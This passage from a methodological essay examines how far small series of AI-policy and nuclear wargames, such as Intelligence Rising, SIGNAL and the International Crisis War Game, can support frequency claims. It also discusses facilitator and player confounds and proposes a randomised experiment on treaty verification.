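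The chess study guards against this by fixing its main analysis and its correction for multiple tests before the games begin. It will also exclude a game only for a documented technical failure identified without looking at the outcome. Organisers of AI games could adopt this exclusion rule immediately, because they may be tempted to drop a run with an odd ending as "not a proper game".

### What small series are good for

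One run can show that an event is possible in a game, and a few dozen runs are quite likely to include even fairly rare events. The table gives the chance of seeing an event at least once, assuming the runs are independent.

| Underlying rate | In 4 runs | In 10 runs | In 43 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 89% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 99% |
| 30% | 76% | 97% | Over 99% |

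An organiser who wants a list of ways an AI treaty could fail would therefore learn a lot from 43 runs and noticeably less from ten. The organiser could start thinking about how to prevent a failure without knowing whether it happens in 5 or 15 per cent of games.

War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* recommends playing out a plan against opponents to look for weak points and variations to study, ideally before anyone has settled on an approach. It also says that, as a rule of thumb, a wargame is not the best way to get an answer if the answer you want is a number.

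That advice is good for percentages in the middle of the scale, but a little too strict near 0 or 100 per cent. If companies raced in 40 of 43 runs, the interval would be 81 to 98 per cent, and even with a ρ of 0.1 it would start above 70. A series of this size can therefore support the claim that companies "almost always" race, provided that someone has defined a race and counted the runs in which one occurred. It is much harder to distinguish "around a third" from "nearly half" with so few runs.

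Small series are also a good source of hypotheses, such as the facilitators' impression that an early pause leads to better endings. If the facilitators tested only that link on new runs, they would be making a single comparison instead of picking the most striking of 66 comparisons.

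## How far do facilitators, rules and players determine the results?

A longer series reduces the effect of luck, but it can't show why a pattern recurs. If companies raced in 400 runs out of 430, the reason could be a pressure that real AI companies would also feel. It could also be a facilitator who rewards racing, a rule that penalises waiting, or a habit of the people who sign up to play. Researchers call such rival explanations confounds. More runs of Intelligence Rising would not remove them, because the same facilitators, rules and kinds of player would shape the new runs too.

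### Three people with four jobs

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design the game, led all 43 runs, supplied the recollections and co-wrote the study. Each of these roles could create a pattern in the results, as the invasions of Taiwan illustrate.

As designers, the three counted computing power as part of "AI talent", so a team that loses access to Taiwan's chips loses research capacity. They also assumed that TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be working by 2026 or 2027, although by the time of writing Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected 2028. An earlier opening date makes an invasion less damaging to American companies. At one player's request, the designers later added a separate mechanic for computing power. This change probably drew players' attention to chips, and so to Taiwan, but the study doesn't give its date.

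The facilitators decide how much research is lost to a blockade, whether a landing succeeds and how other countries react. Their doctorates are in the philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, but ruling on Taiwan mostly requires knowledge of international relations. They are also more likely to remember an invasion than a quiet turn of trade talks. When they wrote up the games, they chose to report roughly what share of runs included an invasion, but not what share included a treaty.

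Gruetzemacher and his co-authors acknowledge most of these problems. They write that facilitators who also designed the game are "both explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They add that these three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks. They reply that the findings are still useful to readers who keep this in mind. That is a good reason to use the findings as a list of things that can happen in such a game, but weak support for claims about what "usually" or "almost always" happens.

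Endings depend especially on the facilitator, because the three facilitators varied in how they decided whether a team's RTAI was safe. Suppose one lets a careful team roll two dice and another lets it roll three, with one success enough for safety. Under the game's usual rule that a 5 or a 6 succeeds, the team has a 56 per cent chance of safety with the first facilitator and 70 per cent with the second. If two such teams deploy, the chance that both are safe is about 31 per cent with the first and 50 per cent with the second. The second facilitator would see many more good endings from identical play, and might conclude that his players had made wiser choices.

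The facilitator can also influence how many teams develop RTAI. Several teams often develop it on the final turn, usually after somebody publishes a breakthrough that the others needed. In the study's example, the breakthrough can come from a team's research, or the facilitator can introduce it as an independent discovery. Nobody has reported how often facilitators introduced one, but each time they did, they made it more likely that several teams would develop RTAI.

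The three facilitators shared lessons between runs. This probably made their rulings more alike, which makes their runs easier to compare, but it can also spread a mistake, and comparing their runs can't reveal a bias that all three share. If Avin tells Fox that the runner-up tends to attack, for example, Fox may start asking the runner-up how it wants to respond, and attacks will become common in his runs too. The two would then agree that the runner-up tends to attack, although Fox had prompted the attacks he saw.

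Some of the conclusions also predate the series. Avin and colleagues had led only a few games with structured rules when they reported that good outcomes often required cooperation on safety, that players in almost all games kept pursuing more advanced technology, and that companies and governments could form stable alliances. The 43-run study repeats all three findings. They may be true of the game, and their recurrence over 43 more runs is some evidence for that. But the people who ruled on those runs already expected these results, so the later study isn't an independent test.

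Wargamers have a partial remedy called a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention it as a way to keep players from doubting the facilitator's objectivity. It would also free the facilitator to teach without deciding who wins. However, the members of a white cell have opinions too, and adding one doesn't show how much the rulings affect the results.

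An organiser could measure how much the facilitator affects results without new runs, by asking several facilitators to rule separately on orders from old ones. Each could read the position in the Paris run when the American team blocked chip exports to China, then write down the chance that China invades Taiwan. If their answers ranged from 5 to 60 per cent, the number of invasions in a series would depend heavily on who led it. If they all fell between 20 and 30 per cent, the choice of facilitator would matter much less.

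### Who led which runs

The three facilitators also worked with different kinds of group. The table counts the runs in the study's list by client.

| Client | Avin alone | Fox alone | Gruetzemacher alone | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University course | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Think tank or NGO | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Student group | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Non-academic training | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
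| Conference | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| AI company | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Academic group | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| All runs | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 43 |

Fox took part in all seven university-course runs, two alone and five with Avin. If those groups signed more treaties than the others, the cause could be the students or Fox, and no calculation could separate the two without data from at least a few university courses in which he did not take part.

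The same runs divide by location, payment and date as follows.

| Runs | Avin alone | Fox alone | Gruetzemacher alone | Shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 21 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Belgium | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sweden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Remote | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 8 |
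| Paid | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 22 |
| After the release of ChatGPT | 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 16 |

Gruetzemacher led seven of the eight remote runs alone, so comparing remote runs with the rest would largely mean comparing him with his colleagues. The "remote" label also doesn't reliably show which runs took place online. According to the study, in-person games resumed in 2022, yet the list gives a country for ten earlier runs. If both are right, those ten were also online, which brings the total to at least 18.

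Running a game online rather than in person may affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the format did not directly affect the stories that emerged. But they also found online players less creative, and they partly blame a lack of creativity for slow and ineffective government policy. If both observations are right, the format should have affected at least the finding about government policy. Gruetzemacher told Axios that online players tend to lose interest or work on their emails. That distraction could easily make a government team look slow.

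The effect of payment is also hard to isolate. Fox's solo runs were mostly paid and Avin's mostly free, so a difference between paid and free runs could be due to the facilitator instead. According to the study's competing interests statement, facilitators earned a fixed rate and often gave up their fee. This reasonably answers any suspicion that clients bought the conclusions, but it doesn't make the paid and free runs comparable.

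Taiwan was invaded in "around a third of the most recent games". Fox alone led six of the last seven runs in the list, which took place from August 2023 to July 2024, and Avin led the other. If "most recent" means roughly those seven, the figure mainly reflects one facilitator's games.

Each of the three facilitators led at least one run alone for each of three kinds of client: think tanks or NGOs, student groups, and training courses. An organiser could code those 19 runs to compare the facilitators while keeping the kind of client roughly constant, although so few runs would reveal only very large differences. For future runs, the charity could draw lots among the facilitators who are free on the day. This would take almost no effort, and over time the choice of facilitator would no longer depend on the client.

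### What the rules produce

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant game mechanics beside each recurring pattern in their study. Readers can use this list to sort the patterns by how much players would have to change their behavior to avoid them.

| Pattern | Relevant rules | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Fast technology tree with built-in side effects; two actions per turn | Nearly guarantee it |
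| Elections disrupt American strategy | A dice roll every second turn | Nearly guarantee it |
| Parties break treaties on RTAI | Optional secret defection check | Encourage it |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | Teams win by having more power or by reaching RTAI safely | Encourage it |
| American companies build autonomous weapons | The technology tree offers them | Encourage it |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | They are separate teams | Leave it to the players |
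| China gives priority to safe AI | None listed | Leave it to the players |

A government has two policy actions per turn, or eight to twelve in a run of four to six turns. It must use them to deal with every harmful side effect, re-election, treaties and its rivalry with the other power. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors report that even forward-looking policies were often not forward-looking enough. This suggests that the rules matter more than the players' timidity, since bolder players also fell behind. The facilitators can defend the speed of the technology because it turned out to be close to that of real progress, but this does not justify the two-action limit, since a real government has many departments working at once. Giving governments four actions in some runs would show how much of their slowness comes from the limit.

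Elections are even more clearly a product of the rules. Suppose a run opens under a Democrat, with elections after the second and fourth turns, and each party has an even chance of winning each one. In 75 per cent of runs, the presidency will pass from a Democrat to a Republican at least once, whatever the players want, and they decide only how much to change afterwards.

China faces no such roll. The facilitators describe the Chinese government as more predictable than the American one and typically more responsible, but part of this contrast arises because the American team can lose office and the Chinese team can't. The designers could reply that the real countries differ in the same way. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but the runs can't be evidence for a difference that the rules build in.

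The facilitators interpret the variety among players' Republican presidents as a sign of real uncertainty about American politics, but it may only reflect how hard players find it to change character mid-game. An organiser could test this by having some elections keep the same party in power but give the presidency to a different player. If strategies collapse after those elections too, the handover explains at least part of the disruption.

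For the patterns in the middle of the table, the rules supply a motive or a suggestion, and players decide whether to act on it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game "implicitly zero sum", meaning that one side tends to gain what another loses, and say that deception should be expected in such a game. The defection check gives players an easy way to deceive. Because the check is optional, the number of broken treaties also depends on how often facilitators use it. A fairer test of players' honesty would drop the check in half of the runs and require teams to use one of their own secret orders to cheat.

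The choice of roles can have a similar effect. In the first structured version, Avin and colleagues gave each government team two characters, the president and the head of defence. Players on a team with a defence chief and no trade or health minister will probably think of military answers sooner. Advice to players matters too. In the earlier free-form games, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should be one the player thought had a 10 per cent chance of happening. A game with four teams and five turns would have 40 policy actions, so if the later runs kept this advice, about four actions would be deliberate long shots and almost every run would contain something startling.

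The designers also limited the game to four teams, which left out most other actors. According to the 43-run study, they tried other teams in the free-form games and found that actors without advanced AI research, or direct power over it, had few options and rarely changed the result. This is a reasonable defence of using four teams, but in those games the facilitator's own view largely determined what such an actor could achieve, so the test partly repeated the designers' assumption. They acknowledge that the game omits start-ups except as outside shocks, although small companies produced much of the leading AI.

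The closeness of the two Chinese teams, which nobody asked for, is the best candidate for a pattern that came from the players. The Chinese government's interest in safety is another candidate, since no rule seems to require it. Players in that role tended to prioritize AI that reliably does what its makers intend, and when China won, teams had often reduced the risks as far as possible.

However, the facilitators noticed that players were more comfortable in Western roles, though they doubted that playing a role confidently made the portrayal accurate. Both patterns may simply reflect what the mostly Western players expect of China.

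Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, describe a game that avoids this difficulty. Their online wargame, SIGNAL, uses three invented countries, Green, Purple and Orange, so that players are less likely to act on their beliefs about real ones. Its rules also settle every move without an adjudicator. Reddie and Goldblum acknowledge that results about invented countries are harder to apply to real states. Intelligence Rising could try the idea in a few runs by giving the Chinese teams' exact scores and powers to a government and company from "Green". If the two still merged, the cause would probably lie in the game, and if they did not, it would probably lie in what players believe about China.

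### Two AI Futures runs with opposite endings

A participant in two runs of the AI Futures exercise reported that the ending reversed when the organisers changed which government was cautious and competent. The first run resembled *AI 2040*, the project's scenario in which superintelligence is delayed. The players' US government was far more capable and far more worried about AI than the participant expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily.

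In the second run, China's government had those qualities instead. It considered both the danger from AI and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

The participant's explanation is that the two governments had different bargaining power. The United States expects to win the race without an agreement, so when it proposes a pause, China is glad to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. China has fewer advanced chips and less influence abroad, and it had nothing to offer an American government that did not fear AI. It couldn't persuade Brazil to back its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. This is a plausible account of how a pause could fail, and it would be worth studying even if the second run were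 the only one.

Comparing the two runs proves little, because they may have differed in more than the government. The AI's goals depend on a random draw. In the second run, the draw produced an AI that wanted power but kept to some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests failed to detect the problem. China's players also made choices that another group might not have made. Someone involved in the exercise thought they could have pushed much harder for an early deal, although they had only about nine months before superintelligence.

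Luck alone could also explain the result. If humans won half of all runs whichever government was cautious, the first run would still end well and the second badly a quarter of the time. Suppose the organisers instead ran each version four times, and humans won all four runs of one version and none of the other. Four wins can be spread over eight runs in 70 ways, and only two of those put all the wins in the same version, so luck would produce such a split about 3 per cent of the time. The organisers would also need to give the AI the same goals in all eight runs, or at least the same mix of goals in each version.

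### Who plays

The players of Intelligence Rising know far more about AI than most people do. In at least 10 of the 43 runs, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training for such work, and in a further 14, at least a couple of players belonged to one of these groups. At least 39 runs therefore included players with some expertise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise makes the players' actions more realistic. It probably does help people who are playing AI companies, but it may be less help to someone playing the president of China.

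All five conference runs took place at events for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and some work on the problem full time. The other groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and the players have tended to be young, well educated and affluent.

This is self-selection, since people who worry about AI are more likely to spend an afternoon on a game about it. In almost every run, at least one team championed AI safety, but the facilitators suggest that this could reflect a player's personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. A group less worried about AI might not have produced such a team. No team held back a dangerous system over imminent safety concerns, and this finding looks stronger because self-selection should have made players more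 willing to do so.

Players are supposed to act as their characters would, so someone who fears AI companies may play a reckless chief executive because they think real ones are reckless. The result would then reflect what worried people believe about chief executives. To check for this, an organiser could ask each player, after a team deploys RTAI, what they would have done in real life and what they think the real person would have done. If most would have waited themselves but expected the real executive to go ahead, the result would mainly reflect their opinion of executives.

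Players in the other 38 runs belonged to existing groups, while those at conferences did not know one another beforehand. Colleagues who will keep working together may be slower to betray each other, or quicker because they know it is only a game. Comparing these runs with the conference runs is hard to interpret because the conference runs had 20 to 60 participants instead of the usual 8 to 12. If they had the usual four teams, each team would have had 5 to 15 people, so any difference in results could come from size as much as from whether the players knew one another.

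Players may also guess what the game is meant to teach. They know that researchers who worry about AI built it, and a facilitator who repeatedly offers a chance to delay deployment gives a strong hint. Some players will respond with a treaty, while others may race because they think a disaster would make a better lesson. Avin and colleagues told players that experts disagree about the game's assumption of a fast timeline, but only in the debrief, after the players had made their decisions.

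An organiser could ask players to write down what they think the game was meant to show before the debrief. Comparing groups that guessed the lesson with groups that didn't would give a first idea of how much guessing it affects the results. A stronger test would be to invite some groups to a game about "technology policy", without mentioning catastrophe, and see whether they play differently.

The players also changed over time. In runs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first turns tended to centre on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. Players in later runs knew more about AI risk and played their roles more confidently. According to the facilitators, this moved the discussion towards races and the difficulty of coordinating. So a rise in racing after 2022 could simply mean that players had learned to expect a race.

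It could also reflect a change of facilitator, because Fox took part in 8 of the 27 runs before ChatGPT and 11 of the 16 after it. None of the three facilitators led many runs alone in both periods. Avin led 10 before and 2 after, Gruetzemacher led 8 and 3, and Fox led 2 and 8. A short quiz about AI before each run would let an organiser compare well-informed and less informed groups from the same year. That would separate the effect of knowledge from most of the other changes.

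### Would experts decide differently?

Thirteen of the 43 runs were for university courses or student groups, and the list of clients has no category for serving officials. Security research suggests that this could affect the results. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave the same counterterrorism problem to military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the officers. The officers were also more inclined to settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one.

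The experiment shows that the share of people who choose an option can depend heavily on who they are. Officers who favour action might be less likely than students to wait in a crisis over AI, but the experiment doesn't show whether officials would deploy RTAI more readily, because "doing something" could also mean ordering a company to stop.

A much larger comparison seems to point the other way. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers ran the same experiment on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. He tested whether each of 162 changes to a scenario or question affected the two groups differently. Only 19 of the differences, about 12 per cent, were statistically significant after he corrected for the large number of tests. Kertzer concluded that elites and the public usually respond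 alike.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found a weakness in this evidence. Most of the changes had no detectable effect on either group. Two groups that both ignore a change will look the same, but they might still respond differently to one that mattered to them. Guntermann and Lenz therefore looked separately at the changes that had a significant effect. The effects on elites and the public differed significantly for 43 per cent of the 28 changes that affected the public and 63 per cent of the 30 that affected elites.

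These higher figures are also uncertain. Many of the elite samples were small, so the significant effects are probably overestimated. Selecting changes with a large measured effect on elites therefore makes a gap between elites and the public more likely to appear. Guntermann and Lenz regard 28 and 30 cases as too few for strong conclusions. The true share is probably higher than Kertzer's 12 per cent, but how much higher is unknown.

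Even if Kertzer is right, students would not be a good source of run frequencies. He compared how much each group responds to a change, while a frequency also depends on how often the group acts that way without the change. Suppose officials attack the leading team in 60 per cent of runs without a treaty and 40 per cent with one, while students do so in 30 and 10 per cent. A treaty reduces attacks by 20 percentage points in both groups, so Kertzer's method would find no difference between them. But an organiser who relied on students would report half as many attacks without a treaty and a quarter as many with one. Students may therefore be good enough for testing whether a rule matters, but organisers need officials to estimate how often officials attack.

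The evidence on attitudes has the same limitation. In foreign policy surveys, Kertzer found that the correlation between elite and public opinion ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year, and from 0.76 to 0.90 after he adjusted for demographics. Guntermann and Lenz found a correlation of 0.87 among experiment participants in the control condition. Options popular with one group therefore tend to be popular with the other. But these correlations don't show whether the groups support an option equally, because a correlation would be perfect even if elites were 30 points more willing than the public to use force on every question.

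Experts also differ among themselves, so replacing students with generals would not remove variation between players. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on online survey experiments that began in 2019, reports that people share no general approach to using nuclear weapons in war. Their choices depended on the situation, how they thought about it and their personal traits. In the small teams of Intelligence Rising, one person unusually eager to punish others could start a war that another team would have avoided.

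A modest remedy is to record who plays. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) surveyed the players of a US–China crisis game before and after play, covering their expertise, age, gender and education. RAND published its players' professional backgrounds for each run of Robot Insurgency. The forms for Intelligence Rising describe the group as a whole, so even a complete set might not show who was playing the president when a war began. With a short survey and a note of each player's role, an organiser could check whether, for example, players with technical backgrounds deploy sooner. Intelligence Rising's facilitators already have the impression that these players concentrate on research breakthroughs and that players from policy concentrate on governance.

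Gruetzemacher and colleagues would also like other teams to develop their own games, and to compare lessons from other parts of the world. If a facilitator in Beijing or Nairobi, with different rules and players, also found that nobody waits, it would be much harder to attribute the result to three researchers and their contacts. But a different result would be hard to interpret, because the facilitator, rules and players would all have changed at once. To learn which change mattered, an organiser has to alter one thing at a time and assign the versions at random, as Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did with 115 teams in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*.

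## What do wargames designed as experiments do differently?

In an experimental wargame, the organisers vary one condition and keep the rest of the game the same. They assign groups to versions at random and choose which outcome to measure before anyone plays. More runs alone can't separate influences that always occur together. For example, Fox took part in every university-course run of Intelligence Rising, so nobody can separate his influence from the students'. Random assignment spreads keen students, harsh facilitators and groups that read alarming news that morning about equally across the versions, along with differences nobody recorded. If the outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the condition that varied is probably the cause.

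Researchers who study nuclear war have done much of this work, partly because they have so little other evidence. As Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* points out, only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time.

### SIGNAL and the smaller bomb

Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues argued for experimental games in *Science* in 2018. Their online game SIGNAL, which has three invented countries and no adjudicator, tests the claims in a long-running dispute about "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as low-yield bombs. Supporters think these weapons help keep the peace by making threats more credible, while critics think leaders would be more willing to use them.

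Reddie and Goldblum report results from a wargame in which three players, two of them with nuclear weapons, compete over five rounds for infrastructure, resources and territory. The two nuclear-armed players had only high-yield weapons in 209 games, and also had tailored ones in another 216. The regression results correspond to nuclear use in 152 of the 209 games and 158 of the 216, or 73 per cent in both versions. Even with 425 games, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 8 percentage points less nuclear use with tailored weapons to 9 points more.

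The 73 per cent figure would be absurd as a forecast, because players wanted the highest score, some came from a website that pays people for small online jobs, and no lives were at stake. But these conditions were the same in both versions, and the experiment depends only on the difference between the versions being informative.

Players also knew which round was the last, when nobody could retaliate. In 41 of the 310 games with nuclear use, it happened only in that round. If the final round is excluded, nuclear use falls to 61 per cent of games with only high-yield weapons and 66 per cent of games with both kinds. This gap is larger than the one with the final round included, but still well within what chance could produce. Intelligence Rising may have a similar problem with teams that deploy RTAI on the last turn, but its organisers can't measure it without a log of every move.

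Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis with the 850 nuclear-armed players as the unit instead of the games. This seems to have added nothing, because the main result is the same as if they had entered every game twice. Either both players used nuclear weapons in all 310 games, or each player's row simply repeats the result of the game.

They also surveyed 208 people on the question, using written crises similar to those in the game. About 33 per cent of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, and 64 per cent did when they had tailored ones as well. But respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from. Among top recommendations, the shares were 9 and 15 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. A researcher who ran only the survey might have reported a large effect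 that players facing live opponents did not show.

### Teams with a secret cyber weapon

Schneider and colleagues ran the International Crisis War Game with 580 players to test whether the ability to hack nuclear command systems makes nuclear war more likely. Each of the 115 teams played the cabinet of an invented state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. A random draw decided whether the team had an "exploit", a way to stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether it had a "vulnerability", meaning the rival had an exploit against it. This gave four versions of the game: exploit only, vulnerability only, both, and neither. Every team got two handouts, and their wording was nearly the same in all four versions, so the handouts didn't single out any group.

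Schneider and her co-authors set out what three competing theories predicted. If fear of losing control leads states to strike first, vulnerable teams should use nuclear weapons most. If uncertainty makes states cautious, vulnerable teams should hold back. If overconfidence is the danger, teams with an exploit should be the most aggressive.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first of two scenarios. In the second, after the neighbour had invaded, 21 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used them, as did 11 per cent of those with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No other team did. If the four versions had equal numbers of teams, that is about six teams with only an exploit and three with both. By chance, all nine would be alike in having or lacking an exploit only about 3 times in 1,000, so the exploit probably mattered. But the difference between six and three could easily be chance,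 so the game doesn't show that a vulnerability makes teams with an exploit more careful.

Many of the vulnerable teams took a different risk by handing launch authority to lower commanders or automating it, so that a cyberattack couldn't disarm them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful attack on the command system. These decisions appeared in the plans that teams wrote alongside their choices from a list of 16 actions, and would not have shown up in a count of nuclear strikes alone.

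To keep the 115 teams comparable, the designers left out any opponent or adjudicator and gave every team the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first. This design can test whether a team would strike, but not whether a treaty lasts, because a treaty needs another party that can break it.

Players also learned that the exploit had a high probability of success, which Schneider and colleagues consider unlikely in reality. They made it so powerful because, if even this exploit had not changed behaviour, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either. Since it did seem to change behaviour, the effect of weaker exploits remains unknown, and somebody would need to repeat the game with one before applying the result to real cyber weapons.

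*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an experiment in early 2023 that instead varied what players knew about AI. The players, who all had at least ten years' experience in national security, faced a crisis with a rival great power. Groups differed in what they knew about the rival's use of AI across its national security system, but this had no observable effect on their strategy. However, there may have been too few games to detect an effect. SIGNAL could not rule out a gap of 9 points with 425 games, and few series with experienced officials will include nearly that many.

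### Changing the assumptions on purpose

In CSIS's best-known series, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham ran a game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, which they describe in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

Only three of the 24 runs used the base case, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*. The other 21 changed its assumptions, which included Chinese amphibious forces being as competent as American ones were late in the Second World War. Written rules settled the fighting, so differences between runs were less likely to come from inconsistent refereeing.

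The designers chose which assumptions to change, so the share of runs that China lost is not a probability of defeat. If they had added ten runs with a weaker Taiwan, the share might have fallen without anyone learning more about the war. The series is useful because it shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on. If China loses under nearly every plausible combination, a reader doesn't have to decide which combination is right. But when each variation has only one or two runs, a surprising result could come from the changed assumption, the players or the dice.

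CSIS later used a similar approach to study a blockade of Taiwan, running the 26 games reported in *Lights Out?*. According to an excerpt in Small Wars Journal (2025), the designers of 21 of those games set one level of escalation for China and another for the United States and Taiwan. One level confined American combat to the blockaded zone, while another allowed attacks on mainland China. This is an efficient way to compare the losses in different wars, but it can't show how often players would choose to escalate, because the designers made that choice for them.

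The organiser of an AI strategy game could use this method to test how the game's built-in speed of AI progress affects outcomes. They could make RTAI possible after four turns in three runs, after six turns in another three, and after eight in three more. These would be too few runs to estimate how often any outcome occurs, but they could show whether a conclusion such as "governments always act too late" still holds when governments have more time.

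### What standardising costs

Many wargamers would object that such games give up what wargames do best, which is to expose players to moves they hadn't thought of. Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. In free play, an opponent is trying to think of those things and can act on them, which isn't possible when players must choose from a fixed list of 16 actions.

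Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider emphasise that a good wargame can closely resemble real decision-making, with people arguing in groups under pressure. Every simplification that makes runs easier to compare risks losing some of that realism. In a talk, Lakkaraju and Reddie contrasted open-ended seminar games, which have large staffs and white cells, with SIGNAL's structured scenarios. Reddie and Goldblum consider the results of traditional games idiosyncratic. That is a fair criticism of using those games to measure how often outcomes occur across runs, but an idiosyncratic game can still expose a flaw in a plan.

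Elizabeth Bartels's 2020 dissertation for RAND's graduate school could settle much of this argument. She sorts policy games by purpose: exploring how a system works, comparing decisions under different conditions, inventing new options, and evaluating a plan. Experiments suit the second purpose. Someone who wants new ideas for an AI treaty should let players do as they like, and would gain little from a control group.

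Standardised games still leave room for surprise. SIGNAL's players proposed promises not to use nuclear weapons first, offered to protect one another, and made and broke alliances, although the experiment was not about any of this. Schneider's teams could explain their choices in their own words. The situation that players face and the definition of the outcome have to stay fixed, but players can say whatever they like to each other, provided that someone records it.

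### An AI race with assigned conditions

At least one experiment has applied this approach to an AI race, with very little role-play. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and earned it more. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared them if they tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, and the risk grew with the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe.

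Fernández Domingos and Han mainly compared a maximum risk of 60 per cent with one of 90 per cent. They had registered in advance their prediction that people would choose Safe more often when the risk was higher, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of the participants' appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

The payoffs may be one reason. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the rival always plays Safe. A company that also always plays Safe gets 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. If it chooses Unsafe just once, it wins outright and gets 8 points from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe round and 100 from the prize, for a total of 110.4. Its risk of a setback is then one ninth of the maximum, which is 10 per cent in the high-risk version and just under 7 per cent in the other, so its expected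 score is about 99 or 103 points. Both scores are far above 59, so the change in risk hardly affected the temptation to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then searched the data for other patterns. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For someone who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds were about 80 per cent higher. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this association was significant in only one of the two full models. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not establish causes. They could test whether falling behind drives people to take risks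 by drawing lots to decide who starts two steps behind.

### A design for testing verification

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest monitoring as a condition to test in future experiments. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising already make cheating harder when the parties have invested in verification, but no published result shows whether verification makes players cheat less. An organiser could test this with a shorter game in which three people play the American government and three play the Chinese one.

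The game should open with a treaty already in force that forbids both countries to train AI systems above a stated size. If players negotiated their own treaties, distrustful groups might sign only when they had good inspections. The organiser would then be comparing different kinds of groups, which drawing lots was meant to prevent.

Each turn, both teams submit secret orders, which may include a forbidden project, but nobody asks them whether they want to cheat. Every team receives the same handout about inspections, except for the chance that inspectors discover a forbidden project. They discover it on a die roll of 6 in the weak version and on a roll of 2 or higher in the strong version. Both versions include inspections because otherwise the handout would suggest cheating to only half the groups.

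When inspectors find a project, the other government learns of it and decides how to respond. The rules should not add a penalty. If a team automatically lost half its research when its project was discovered, players would only need to do the arithmetic, and the results would mostly reflect the size of the penalty.

A run counts as a defection if either government orders a forbidden project while the treaty is in force. The organiser has to count orders rather than discoveries. Suppose 20 groups each cheat once under weak inspections and 10 under strong ones. Inspectors would find about three of the 20 projects and eight of the 10, so cheating would appear to have more than doubled when it had halved.

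Several of the earlier problems have simple solutions here. After the fourth turn, the organiser can roll a die to decide whether the game continues, so that no team knows which turn is the last. The facilitator can look up the results of orders in a printed table instead of judging them. The coders can work from the orders alone, without knowing which handout the group had. Before finalising any of this, the organiser should let a few groups play freely and look for loopholes, such as training a model in a third country, and then rewrite the treaty to cover them.

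The number of runs needed depends on how large an effect the organiser wants to detect. The table shows how many runs give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if 70 per cent of groups defect under weak inspections.

| Groups that defect under strong inspections | Runs of each version | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 84 |
| 50% | 93 | 186 |
| 55% | 163 | 326 |

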